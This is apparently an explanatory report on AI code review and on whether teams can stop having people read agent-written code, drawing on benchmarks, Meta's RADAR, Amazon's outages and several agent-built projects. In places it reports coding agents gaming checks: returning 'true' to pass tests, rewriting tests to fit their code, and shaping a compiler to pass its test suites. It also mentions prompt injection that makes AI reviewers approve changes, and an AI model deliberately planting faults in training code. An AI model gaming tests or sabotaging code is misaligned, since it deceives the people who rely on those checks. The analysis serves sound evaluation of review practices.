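Without a human reviewer, even the best model would have let through more than a fifth of these flaws. In 68% of the misses, the model reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but gave the wrong explanation. For example, a nine-line change to curl, a tool for transferring data, left a request pointing to memory that the program could later free. All eight models commented on that file, but four described memory that the program never frees, nearly the opposite problem, and the GPT models reported a logic bug. A programmer who followed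 those comments would have checked the right file but might have fixed a different problem.

The models also had trouble with flaws that spanned several files. On average they found 70% of flaws that involved one file but only 39% of those that involved five or more.

More thorough review can raise detection rates. Anthropic's security review system raised Opus 5.5's rate from 73.8% to 81.5% on the 260 changes it completed, but it cost about ten times as much and reported an average of 8.4 problems per change instead of 2.5, all of which someone has to read. OpenAI's security plugin lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's detection rate by 8.3 points, mostly because more of its reviews reported no problems.

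### Sound changes that they reject

Yang and colleagues also had the models review a repaired version of each change. Opus 5.5 reported at least one problem in 85% of these, and GLM 5.3 in 97%. The repaired code may have had other faults, and the instructions asked for every plausible one, so these figures are not false rejection rates. But a team that blocked every change with a reported problem would merge very little.

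*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a more direct measurement by Mahmud, in which twelve current models judged matched pairs of correct and faulty hardware designs written in Verilog. All but one of the models missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but they rejected from 2% to 59% of the correct ones. A test with only faulty designs would have made nearly all the models look equally good.

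### Shared blind spots

When reviewing code, a model may miss the same kinds of mistakes it tends to make when writing it. If it interpreted "within 30 days" as fewer than 30 when it wrote the shop's refund function, it may interpret the phrase the same way in review and approve the mistake. Starting a new session removes its earlier reasoning from the input but doesn't change how it tends to interpret such phrases. A model from another company may interpret them differently, though companies train their models on much of the same public code.

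*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared models reviewing their own programs with models reviewing programs written by a different model, using 116 programming contest problems. The reviewing model examined each program without running it and submitted a final version. The researchers tested the programs before and after the review.

| Author | Reviewer | Passed before review | Passed after review | Programs repaired | Programs broken |
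|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

GPT-5.5 repaired 21 of its own 33 faulty programs, and Opus repaired only five more. Each reviewer repaired three of Opus's ten faulty programs. Blind spots therefore don't seem to have been the main problem here. The biggest difference was that GPT-5.5 broke 13 of Opus's working programs. A reviewer that could only comment would have done less harm, if the author ignored its bad advice.

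The results also suggest that a team should have its stronger model write the code. Opus alone solved 91.4% of the problems at $0.23 each. When GPT-5.5 wrote the code and Opus reviewed it, they solved 89.7% at $0.44 each.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, found more benefit from mixing models. Claude Opus 4.6 had written 30 pieces (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), which contained 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. The evidence is also weak because Song has no raw output for the same-model reviews and had to discard one set of them whose origin was uncertain.

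The results from Yang and colleagues show more clearly that different models miss the same flaws. If Grok 4.6, GPT-6 Sol and GLM 5.3 made independent mistakes, all three would be expected to miss the same three or four flaws out of 265, but they missed the same 27. All eight models in the study missed 23, when independent mistakes would have left less than one. Yang and colleagues can't tell whether those flaws were very hard to find, the models had learned from the same data, or the judge was too strict. Whatever the reason, a team can't multiply the miss rates of several AI reviewers to estimate how many flaws all of them will miss.

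### How teams use AI reviewers

Letting AI review its own code is already common. In *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders* (2026), Kerner reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers. Of those surveyed, 47% said their organizations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits if firms see review as a problem that needs new tools.

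In the survey that produced the 47% figure, 82% of respondents said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, and 74% said that a person always or usually verifies what an AI reviewer flags. The 47% figure therefore doesn't mean that nearly half of these organizations have dropped human review. The extra checking may help explain why people at Microsoft who used AI for review had no less trouble keeping up. Only 22% of respondents said their organizations track the defects that reach production, so most would struggle to tell whether AI review was working.

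Accountability is also unsettled. LeadDev asked who should be accountable for a change that one AI agent wrote, another reviewed and an automated system merged. The most common answer, from 48% of respondents, was the person who requested the change. Another 14% chose the person who approved it.

### Pull requests that only AI reviewed

A study of GitHub seems to show that changes do badly when only AI reviews them. Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, examined 3,109 pull requests from the AIDev collection. Their main comparison covers those that received comments but no formal approval or request for changes:

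| Who commented | Pull requests | Merged | Closed without merging | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only AI reviewers | 281 | 45.2% | 34.9% | 19.9% |
| Only people | 1,176 | 68.4% | 21.6% | 10.0% |

This doesn't show that AI review causes rejection. An AI reviewer comments automatically, while a person who comments has often already decided that the change is worth finishing. If a maintainer abandons a project but leaves its AI reviewer running, the reviewer keeps commenting on new pull requests that nobody merges, and each one counts as an AI-reviewed change that failed.

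The comparison also doesn't adjust for possible differences in the projects and the changes. Its "AI" group includes static analysis tools as well as AI reviewers. One of these tools, GitHub's security scanner, commented on 36 of the 98 AI-only pull requests that people closed without merging.

Chowdhury and colleagues blame unhelpful comments. In 60% of those 98 pull requests, fewer than about a third of the comments addressed a problem the researchers considered important. But they didn't calculate this share for the AI-only pull requests that people merged, so the comments there may have been just as unhelpful. They acknowledge that correlation does not imply causation, yet still conclude that AI reviewers can't replace people. The benchmarks support that conclusion better than the merge rates do. Measuring the effect of AI review on merging would require randomly assigning pull requests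 to AI or human reviewers.

### Meta's system for low-risk changes

Even if an AI reviewer misses a fifth or more of serious flaws, a team might use it alone on changes that are unlikely to contain any. The team would need a reliable way to identify those changes. In the LeadDev survey, 68% of respondents said that reviewers don't consistently know which changes need deeper scrutiny.

Meta has automated this decision with a system called RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), which Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) describe in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*. Meta built RADAR because the amount of code was growing faster than the company's capacity to review it. Over a year, the number of changes per developer rose by 51%, and the number of significant lines per human-merged change rose by 105.9%. If both figures applied to the same changes, each developer would be producing about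 three times as much code. Meta attributes more than 80% of the growth to AI agents. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

RADAR first identifies whether a person, a fixed script or an AI system wrote the change, and treats each differently. A fixed script makes the same mechanical edit in many places, such as replacing an old function name. Once Meta has approved the script, RADAR can accept its changes without an AI review of each one.

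Many of the AI-written changes come from RACER, Meta's agent for routine maintenance. RACER follows runbooks, each a set of prepared instructions for one type of task, such as removing unused code. A runbook qualifies for RADAR only if its changes caused no production incidents in the past 60 days and people rarely reverted or rejected them. Meta also limits how many changes each runbook can merge in a day, up to 2,000 for the most trusted. It permanently bars some runbooks that have caused incidents.

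RADAR then applies rules that exclude open-source code, code subject to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (a US law on financial reporting) and anything that requires extra reviews. For changes by people, it also checks whether the author has a suitable role and belongs to a team that responds to failures. It excludes changes that a reviewer has already rejected or that touch certain sensitive files.

RADAR then compares the change with a risk threshold. A machine-learning model predicts how likely each change is to cause harm, mainly a production incident, and ranks it against other changes. The default thresholds depend on the source:

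| Source of the change | Risk score needed | AI review of each change |
|---|---|---|
| Approved fixed script | None | No |
| RACER, trusted runbook | Among the safest 50% | Yes |
| RACER, other runbook | Among the safest 20% | Yes |
| Person | Among the safest 5% | Yes |

Each part of the company can set its own thresholds. One part has relaxed its threshold for automated changes so far that it effectively relies on the AI reviewer instead.

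The AI reviewer reads the changed code and sorts each edit into categories. Removing unused code, adding tests and reformatting count as safe. Likely bugs, security weaknesses and major restructuring count as risks. RADAR approves the change only if every edit is in a safe category and the reviewer reports a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. If the reviewer finds any sign of risk, the change goes to a person. The reviewer assigns the score itself, so an 8 doesn't necessarily mean it is right 80% of the time.

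RADAR also requires the change to pass automated checks. Approved changes from automated sources then wait for a set time before merging, so that a person can still object. This is a weaker safeguard than ordinary review because nobody has to look at the change. When thousands of changes pass through in a day, most may merge without anyone opening them.

For changes written by people, RADAR has two levels of approval. A change that passes the first can merge immediately and get its human review afterward. If it also meets stricter criteria, it needs no human review. The author can still choose to wait for a reviewer.

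By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 (62%) of them. At its peak, it reviewed about 25,000 a day.

### Is RADAR as safe as it looks?

People reverted RADAR-reviewed changes a third as often as other changes, and RADAR-reviewed changes caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. These figures show that Meta can merge many changes this way with few serious failures. They don't show that RADAR reviews code as well as people do, because it selects changes that are unlikely to fail.

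Selection alone could produce a very large difference in incident rates. Adams and colleagues illustrate the risk score with an example in which flagging 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. If 100,000 changes caused 100 incidents, the 10,000 flagged changes would cause 60 and the other 90,000 would cause 40. The unflagged changes would therefore cause incidents at less than a thirteenth of the rate of the flagged ones, even without AI review. RADAR usually accepts at most the safest half of changes, and it excludes sensitive code and runbooks with recent incidents.

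Meta's method of calculation may also make the revert and incident rates look too low. The paper gives reverts and incidents as a share of the changes that RADAR reviewed, but RADAR merged only 62% of those. People may have merged many of the rest, but any that never merged could not have caused an incident or needed reverting, so including them lowers the rates. If none of the rest merged, the true rates would be about 1.6 times as high, still well below those for other changes.

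According to the paper, experts examined RADAR's incidents and found none that a human reviewer had detected. This apparently means that a reviewer would not have caught any of them. That finding would be more relevant than the ratio, but people at the same company made the judgement in hindsight, and the paper doesn't describe their method.

Meta also relaxed its risk threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50% and concluded that safety did not suffer. But the reported revert and incident rates cover all the changes RADAR has reviewed. Without separate rates from before and after the threshold changed, a rise among the newly eligible changes could be hidden in the overall rates.

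A randomized trial would settle the question. Meta could send a random half of the changes RADAR has approved to human reviewers and merge the rest as usual. Since both groups would be equally risky at the start, any later difference would come from the human review.

Incidents may be too rare to measure the effect of human review. Suppose one approved change in 50,000 causes an incident, and human review would halve that rate. Meta would need more than 4 million changes to have a good chance of detecting the difference, and people would have to review half of them. Reverts are a less precise measure of harm, but they are more common. If human review lowered the revert rate from 1% to 0.5%, about 10,000 changes would be enough.

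Meta could also use its existing data to compare changes on either side of the risk threshold. A trusted runbook's change at the 49th percentile of risk can merge without human review, while one at the 51st goes to a reviewer. The two are almost equally risky, so a jump in reverts or incidents at the threshold would indicate how much the reviewer matters. The comparison would reveal little about the safest changes, but it would be most informative near the threshold, where Meta has to decide whether to relax it again.

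RADAR's effect on speed is also unclear. The paper reports that it reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%", but a time cannot fall by more than 100%. Perhaps human-reviewed changes took 330% longer than RADAR's, which would amount to a reduction of about 77%. The paper also reports that the median time spent waiting for and undergoing review was 35% lower for RADAR's changes. Both figures compare RADAR's changes with human-reviewed ones that were probably more difficult.

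CodeRabbit has a simpler system for sorting changes. Its chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that most of the company's low-risk changes ship without human review. If an engineer ships risky changes without asking for a review, the company sends that engineer's changes to a human reviewer until their record improves. Gill recommends that an engineer who owns the area always review changes to payments, access rights, databases and interfaces that several programs share. The shop's discount function would need this review even if an agent had changed only one line.

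### Human sign-off after failures

Some firms have added human review after something went wrong. An engineer at one such firm told Chen and Stratton about a new rule requiring senior approval of AI-generated code. Amazon is the best-known case, although it disputes much of the press reporting.

In March 2026 the Financial Times reported on an internal email and briefing about recent outages of Amazon's shopping site. According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, the briefing described a "trend of incidents" and linked it to changes made with the help of AI. The Decoder also reports that junior and mid-level engineers now need a senior engineer's approval for all such changes.

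Amazon disputes that AI caused the outages. It says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that the cause of that incident was "unrelated to AI". It blames an engineering team's mistake, and systems that let the mistake spread too far. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon also said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code, and that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an agent had taken from an outdated internal wiki.

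If an agent gave the bad advice, the incident seems related to AI, though Amazon may still be right that AI-written code was not to blame. Fortune also cites a Financial Times report that an early version of a document for a meeting on the outages listed AI-assisted changes as a factor, and that someone removed this before the meeting. Without the incident reports, outsiders can't tell whether the deletion was a correction or an attempt to avoid embarrassment.

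Amazon seems to have tightened its rules. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that the company announced a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 systems that directly affect shoppers. Engineers on these systems must reportedly get two reviews and document their changes before releasing them, whether or not they used AI.

Amazon itself confirms a similar step in its cloud business. After the Financial Times linked a December 2025 service interruption to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls and said the same thing could happen with any developer tool. Its new safeguards still included "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning access to the systems that customers use. This review controls who or what can alter a running system and may not involve reading code.

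Amazon has not published failure rates from before and after these changes, so it isn't known whether they helped. The changes are consistent with Meta's approach, since Amazon added reviewers on systems where a failure would do the most damage and Meta removed them where it expected the least damage. A second reviewer might not have prevented the wiki incident, because the same outdated page could have misled them. Correcting the page would have removed the bad advice, and limiting how many systems one engineer could affect would have reduced the damage.

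## Should people stop reviewing code?

Meta stopped requiring human review for its safest changes, while Amazon added reviewers to its most critical systems. A few teams have gone further than Meta and no longer require anyone to read any of their code. In early 2026, three of these teams described what they relied on instead.

### Software that nobody had to read

StrongDM sells software that controls which employees can use which computer systems. In July 2025 it set up a three-person AI team whose rules forbid people to write or review code. McCarthy (2026) explains in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* that ordinary tests were not enough, because agents passed narrow tests by writing functions that simply returned "true" and could also rewrite a test to match their code.

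The team therefore uses scenarios, which describe a user's task from start to finish, and often keeps them outside the code base. For example, a new employee might ask for access to a spreadsheet, get a manager's approval and lose access a week later. A language model judges many runs of each scenario. McCarthy calls the share of runs that would probably satisfy the user "satisfaction".

The runs use "digital twins", which imitate Slack, Jira, the login service Okta and three Google office products. The twins have no usage limits, so the team can run thousands of scenarios an hour. It can also test failures that would be dangerous on the real services. But a twin is misleading wherever it differs from the real service. Willison (2026) reports in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* that the team reduces this risk by requiring each twin to work with the common software libraries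 for connecting to the real service.

A satisfaction score doesn't distinguish between small and large failures. If 99% of runs would satisfy the user, the other 1% could respond slowly or give strangers access to payroll files. McCarthy publishes no defect figures. Newman and colleagues mention that people online have criticized the quality of code released by such factories. Ordman (2026) reports in *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization* that another security company bought StrongDM in March, but the sale is not evidence of how well the unread code works.

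OpenAI's project was larger. The company's coding agent, Codex, wrote an entire product, including its tests and documentation (Lopopolo, 2026, *Harness engineering*). In five months, a team that began with three engineers merged about 1,500 pull requests, and the codebase grew to about a million lines. Hundreds of OpenAI employees have used the product. People may review changes but don't have to. Codex reviews its own work, asks other agents for reviews, and revises until all the reviewing agents approve. It can also start the product, operate it through a browser and read its logs to test requirements such as "starts in under 800 milliseconds".

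Lopopolo gives no defect rate either, but says the code gradually got worse. Codex copied whatever patterns it found, including bad ones, and the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. They later wrote their preferences down as rules and had agents look for violations and propose fixes.

Tessl, which interviewed Lopopolo later, reports that output rose from 3.5 to 70 pull requests per engineer per week. Lopopolo's own account gives 3.5 as the daily figure, which must be right, because three engineers merging 3.5 each per week would have merged only about 230 in five months. Output therefore rose about fourfold, not the twentyfold that Tessl's figures imply.

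The third project has had the most outside testing. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 of Anthropic's Claude agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can run. The agents took two weeks, cost just under $20,000 and produced 100,000 lines of code. The compiler could build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and passed 99% of the tests in most test suites for C compilers.

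The agents worked without supervision, so Carlini spent most of the effort on their tests and other feedback. At one point all 16 agents got stuck on the same fault in building Linux. Carlini then used GCC, an established compiler, as a reference. A test program compiled a random selection of Linux's files with the new compiler and the rest with GCC. If the result didn't work, the new compiler had miscompiled one or more of the selected files, and the agents could narrow down which. Different agents could then work on different faults.

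Carlini acknowledged that the compiler produced slow programs, relied on GCC for one step in starting Linux on some machines, and often lost existing features when the agents added new ones. Outsiders soon found more serious faults by testing it on randomly generated programs. It translated 14 of 101 programs from one generator and 5 of 101 from another incorrectly, so those programs would run but produce wrong results.

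Regehr (2026), whose research group made both generators, had Codex repair the faults one by one. After 11 repairs, about 200,000 new programs from each generator exposed no further errors.

### The argument for ending review

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, makes the most direct academic case for dropping mandatory human review. The paper contains no new data. Its argument, together with those of other advocates, depends on four premises:

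1. People find few faults that good automated checks would miss.
2. People can't read code as fast as agents write it.
3. Automated checks can express what matters about a change.
4. Teams can undo failures cheaply.

If all four claims are true, reviewers delay changes without preventing much harm. But the second could be true on its own, in which case a team would be unable to read everything and would still suffer from faults that reviewers would have caught.

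### Do people find what checks miss?

Monperrus relies partly on older studies, including the 2015 Microsoft paper *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*. Newer evidence comes from *Attempting to reverse engineer code review* (Cate, 2026), an audit of an open-source team. Cate had AI agents study 4,176 comments by 12 reviewers and turn the recurring ones into 57 checks. The agents then applied these checks to about 500 recently merged pull requests, as they were when the first reviewer saw them. They found about 700 problems, 71% of which no human or AI reviewer had mentioned.

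| Kind of problem | Number of checks | Raised by a person or an AI reviewer | Raised by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requires judgement, such as how parts of a program running at once affect each other | 12 | 75% | 43% |
| Style | 11 | 32% | 22% |
| Missing tests | 8 | 14% | 9% |
| Other problems that CI could detect | 26 | 10% | 5% |

People were worst at catching the problems that are easiest to automate. They did much better on problems that require judgement, though AI reviewers alone raised another 32% of those. The figures for problems that require judgement are probably too high, because the agents had derived the checks from these reviewers' comments and could see the reviews while looking for problems.

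Most of the missed problems also seem to have done little harm so far. Cate traced 345 of them and found that programmers had later fixed a bug on the same lines in 20 cases, compared with about 17 expected from other new code in the same pull requests. But the follow-up lasted only two to 42 days and could not measure whether the code had become harder to change.

The audit is strong evidence for automating routine checks but weaker evidence for removing human reviewers, because it covers only problems that reviewers had raised often enough to become rules. Maintainers in METR's study rejected about 60% of the test-passing patches from older agents, for reasons the tests didn't cover.

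Monperrus would have AI reviewers take over this work too. The best current models find about three quarters of security flaws that projects had merged, which supports this proposal better than the older studies of AI review that the paper cites. To catch flaws that one model misses, Monperrus proposes requiring several independent agents to agree. Yang and colleagues found that different models tend to miss the same flaws, so this helps less than it seems to.

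Unlike people, AI reviewers are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a code comment to make the model approve the change. Monperrus accepts that nobody has a complete defense against it. A project that takes code from strangers therefore has a stronger reason to keep human reviewers than a company whose own staff run all its agents.

### Can reading keep pace?

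Kemerer and Paulk found 200 lines an hour to be an effective review rate. At that rate, reading OpenAI's million lines would take 5,000 hours, but three full-time engineers work only about 2,500 hours in five months. Reading the C compiler would take 500 hours and, at $100 an hour, cost $50,000, more than twice what it cost to write.

Cate (2026), in *What validation looks like in a two-person software factory*, reports that a two-person team went from merging 31 pull requests in April to 931 in November. Reviewing November's changes at even 20 minutes each would have taken 310 hours, nearly all of two people's working time that month.

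In *What are code reviews even for?*, Houck (2026), who works at the developer research company DX, thinks teams have caused much of the burden themselves. Houck notes that reviewers have long asked for small, well-explained changes and often not received them. In a 2016 study at Microsoft, only 26% of developers said they always described their changes in detail. Better habits would make reviews easier, but splitting a million lines into small pull requests doesn't reduce the amount of code to review.

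A team could also write less code. Chen and Stratton found that firms' finished work grew much less than their code did, so some of the code that overwhelms reviewers may not be worth having. Alternatively, the team could review only some of its code. *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code* (Laycock, 2026) recommends "review by exception", in which people read changes that alter a system's basic design, cross a security boundary, could affect a great deal if they went wrong, or leave the team unsure.

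At some firms, agents therefore produce code too quickly for people to read all of it carefully. People could still read the most important tenth, and under Monperrus's proposal they would still approve high-risk changes, new architecture and code for which the law holds a named person responsible. Laycock and Monperrus disagree mainly about what should replace human review of the rest. Monperrus wants AI to review it, while Laycock thinks this would automate a ceremony that teams should question.

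### Can checks express what matters?

In Cate's audit, 45 of the 57 checks were style rules, tests or CI checks, and only 12 needed an AI reviewer's judgement. The agents also found 16 habits that they advised against enforcing automatically, because authors had objected to them at least once. A team can do the same exercise on a smaller scale. Aviator's *Shipping Code Without Human Verification* suggests sorting the last 1,000 review comments into those a fixed rule could replace, those a test could replace and those that need judgement. Aviator sells tools for releasing AI-written code, so it benefits if teams automate more.

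OpenAI's engineers turned many of their preferences into fixed rules. For example, they divided each part of the product into layers and wrote a rule about which layers may depend on which others. When a change breaks the rule, the error message includes instructions for Codex to fix it. The rule applies to every change, so a human reviewer doesn't have to notice each violation.

The C compiler shows how checks can leave out something important. Its tests covered many existing C programs, but random programs quickly exposed errors. Lattner (2026), who created the widely used LLVM compiler tools, read the code and concluded in *The Claude C Compiler* that the agents had designed parts of it to pass the tests instead of handling C programs in general. Jones, in *An LLM generated C compiler*, found that at least one optimization had no effect in a few basic tests, although the compiler contained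 code meant to perform it.

Advocates of automated checking can reply that better checks led to fixes for the errors the random programs exposed, and that nobody had to understand the compiler to fix them. Regehr gave Codex only short failing programs and two reliable compilers for comparison, and judged the repairs only by whether they seemed to work. A run of 200,000 tests then found no errors, and it would probably have found one if more than about 1.5 in 100,000 such programs had still failed.

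This is the best evidence that a team can correct a large program without reading it, but few programs are as easy to check as a C compiler. The C language has a written standard, and Regehr could use two mature compilers and decades of work on testing tools. There is no second, correct version of the online shop to compare it with. Regehr also expects the compiler to have more faults in parts of C that the two generators don't use.

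An expert still had to judge the tests. In one case, a test program broke the rules of C, so no result was right or wrong, but Codex tried to repair the compiler anyway. Regehr noticed and threw away the repair, which could have made the compiler worse.

Some requirements are hard to write as a test. Monperrus considers a change that collects more data about users than they would reasonably expect. The code may work perfectly, but whether the company should collect the data is an ethical question. Monperrus replies that teams should settle such questions when they write the requirements, and should watch for problems after release. That works if someone foresees the question, but an agent may add the data collection on its own while fixing something else. A person who reads the change might then be the first to ask about it.

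### Can a team undo failures cheaply?

Lopopolo's team lets few checks block a merge because "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". Lopopolo says this would be irresponsible at a slower pace of work. But the harm from a failure depends at least as much on what the software does as on the pace of work. The product's users were OpenAI employees and a group of outside testers, who could presumably tolerate a broken feature for a few hours.

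Code review is worthwhile when catching a fault costs less than dealing with it after release. Suppose a review takes $60 of a programmer's time, 5% of the changes that pass the automated checks are faulty, and the reviewer catches 60% of those. The team then pays $60 / (0.05 × 0.6), or $2,000, for each fault caught. The team should keep the review if a typical fault would cost $20,000 to find and repair after release, but not if it would cost $100.

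The cost of catching each fault rises as agents improve. If only 0.5% of the changes are faulty, each catch costs $20,000. The case for reviewing ordinary changes therefore gets weaker, unless the remaining faults are more harmful or reviewers learn to pick out the riskiest changes. The calculation leaves out the delays that review causes and the knowledge that reviewers gain from it.

Cate's two-person team reports that it made eight urgent fixes to its live product in August, seven of them for defects. In November it made four, only one of them for a defect, although it merged 931 pull requests. This suggests that a small team can merge quickly without constant emergencies. The count of urgent fixes doesn't show the overall defect rate, because it omits defects that could wait for an ordinary release and those nobody noticed.

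Late discovery also makes a fault harder to undo. A team that merges 30 changes a day will have merged about 200 more a week after the faulty one, and some of them may depend on it. Bad design is even harder to reverse because no single change causes it. OpenAI's cleanup agents are meant to repair it continuously, but Lopopolo says the team doesn't yet know whether the design of such a product will stay coherent over several years.

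### A throwaway tool, a payment system and the next AI model

Suppose an employee of the online shop needs a program to combine three stock lists once, before the company moves to a new warehouse. The employee can check the result by comparing the total with the original lists and counting a few shelves. If the program is wrong, an agent can write another in minutes. All four premises hold well enough here that reading the code would waste time.

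This depends on what the program can reach. If it can change the live stock database, a mistake could cancel real orders. The shop should give the program a copy of the lists and no other access. The shop should also delete the program afterward, because employees may otherwise keep using an unchecked tool for regular work.

The shop's payment system is very different. Automated checks can cover much of it, such as whether refunds exceed the original payment. But an agent may still write card numbers to a log, as in the earlier example, and the shop can't undo the leak once a thief has read them. It also can't easily recover refunds sent to the wrong people. These mistakes are expensive enough to justify paying for careful human review, even if most reviews find nothing. Monperrus would probably keep human approval here too, and Laycock certainly would.

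StrongDM is an exception because its AI team built software for managing permissions without human review. If McCarthy published figures showing that outside experts had found few security flaws in it, that would be much stronger evidence for ending review than anything from an internal tool. Until then, the example shows only that a security company was willing to take the risk.

For code that trains an AI company's next model, checks can be slow, expensive and misleading. Suppose an agent rewrites the program that removes test questions from the training data, and the new version misses some of them. The next model is then trained on those answers, so its test scores go up and every automatic comparison favors the faulty change. A reviewer who reads the code and knows what the program is for might notice the mistake, but a team that looks only at scores would think the change was an improvement.

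Undoing such a fault can require repeating weeks of training. If the company has already used the model to write code or training data for its successor, it also has to work out what the fault affected. An AI model could also insert a fault deliberately, and tests designed to find accidental faults might not catch it.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) summarizes Anthropic's account of how the team behind Claude Code, its coding agent, writes and checks code. Claude writes about 90% of the team's code, and nobody on the team keeps the whole code base in mind. One pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight.

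These figures don't show how well people check training code. Claude Code is a product that uses a finished model, so its team can test most changes in minutes and release a correction the next day. Google DeepMind's figure of 88% for changes that still need a person includes steering the AI as well as reading the code. It would be more useful to know what share of changes to training data, scoring programs and safety tests someone other than the author had read, and how many planted faults those readers caught.

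A company could let agents change small experiments freely, as with the stock program, and still protect its main training run by requiring careful review before any change reaches that run or the tests that decide whether a model is safe to release. Reviewers would have much less code to read, but the rule would fail if an experiment's faulty result led the company to make a bad decision.

### Who answers for code nobody has read?

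If the shop overcharges a customer, the customer can complain to the shop, whether a person or an AI wrote the refund function. Responsibility is harder to assign within the company, because the manager wrote the request, an agent wrote the code, other agents approved it, and an engineer set up the system that merged it. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) says StrongDM's approach inverts how people assign responsibility for software, and warns that existing regulation is not ready for it.

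According to Newman and colleagues, guidelines from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security advice, and Debian, a volunteer-run version of Linux, require human review of every pull request, both for security and so that a person takes responsibility. Debian can enforce its rules on its own contributors, but OWASP's guidance binds only the organizations that adopt it.

Industry standards often emphasize independence more than human reading. Version 4 of the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, which card companies impose on businesses that handle card data, requires a review of custom software before release but allows automated tools to do it. If people do the review, the code's author cannot be one of them. The shop could therefore comply without anyone reading each line, though the standard also requires an authorized person to approve changes to live systems.

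DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, requires independent verification for many aspects of the most critical software. This normally means verification by someone other than the developer, though a tool that achieves the same thing also qualifies. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires public companies to maintain controls over their financial reporting. It doesn't mention code review, but many companies comply partly by having a second person approve changes to financial software.

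These rules predate coding agents, and it isn't obvious how to apply them to agents' work. An engineer who asks an agent for a change and then reviews it might count as an independent reviewer or as the author. A Claude agent that reviews another Claude agent's work runs as a separate process but may miss the same errors. Regulators will need to decide what counts as independent before they can judge whether a company's reviews qualify.

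Requiring a person to approve each change doesn't guarantee that they exercise judgement. An engineer who has to approve 50 changes in a morning can take the blame for a fault but has little chance of preventing it. Many developers still want people to make the final decision. In a study that Houck cites, one told researchers, "I don't want AI to just act as a red-light / green-light."

A more realistic arrangement might make people responsible for decisions they can examine. One person could answer for the specification, another for the automated checks, and a third for the decision to release. Aviator calls this being "on the loop" instead of in it, because people maintain the checking system instead of approving each change. If the refund function failed on day 30, the company could ask who decided what "within 30 days" meant and why no test covered that case. The arrangement would be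 fair only if those people also had the authority to stop a release.

Lattner, who now runs the software company Modular, takes a stricter view. Modular's engineers must understand and answer for AI-written work as fully as if they had written it by hand. This rule avoids any gap in responsibility, but it limits the company's output to what its engineers can understand.

### What a team loses when nobody understands its system

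A company could assign responsibility perfectly and still have nobody who knows how its software works. Researchers call this "cognitive debt", and they call the loss of the reasons behind a system's design "intent debt". Houck fears that dropping review will increase both, because reviews spread knowledge and show junior engineers how experienced ones think.

Laycock shares the fear but doubts that mandatory review is a good remedy, because the author of a change has already made the interesting decisions by the time a reviewer sees it. Laycock wants engineers to understand systems rather than diffs, and would have them design systems together at a whiteboard and work in pairs so that they learn while the decisions are still being made.

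The survey by Newman and colleagues partly supports each of them. Of the respondents who could compare reviews before and after AI-assisted coding, 62% said that reviews now felt less like a chance to mentor the author, while 19% disagreed. One engineer complained of being "just a pass through back to these LLMs". Keeping review mandatory therefore doesn't preserve all of its value for teaching.

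But opinions split on whether review had become less useful for understanding the code base, with 43% agreeing and 38% disagreeing. One developer called review "my main mechanism for understanding what's happening in the product" and was therefore reluctant to hand it over to an agent. If a team drops review without adding the design sessions and pair programming that Laycock recommends, it loses this knowledge. Those sessions use up some of the hours that the team saves by skipping review.

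Agents can supply some of the missing knowledge. Monperrus suggests having them explain each change on demand. OpenAI's team stores its plans and design decisions alongside the code, and an agent regularly checks for outdated pages. Written records can be better than a colleague's memory. However, a model explaining faulty code may describe what the code was supposed to do instead of what it does, and someone who has never studied the system will have trouble noticing the difference.

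The loss matters most when the agents get stuck. Near the end of the compiler project, Carlini tried hard to remove several of its limitations and mostly failed, because new features and fixes kept breaking features that already worked. Anyone taking over would have had to learn 100,000 lines of code that no person had written. Newer agents might well succeed where those failed, so a team can reasonably wait for better models if the software is a research project, but a hospital or a bank can't wait while its system is down.

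Before a team decides to stop reading the code its agents write, it should test how well its engineers still understand the system. It could plant a fault in a copy of the system, ask an engineer to find the cause without an agent, and time the search. If the engineer takes 20 minutes, the team probably knows its system well enough. If nobody has found the fault by the end of the day, the team depends on its agents in an emergency.
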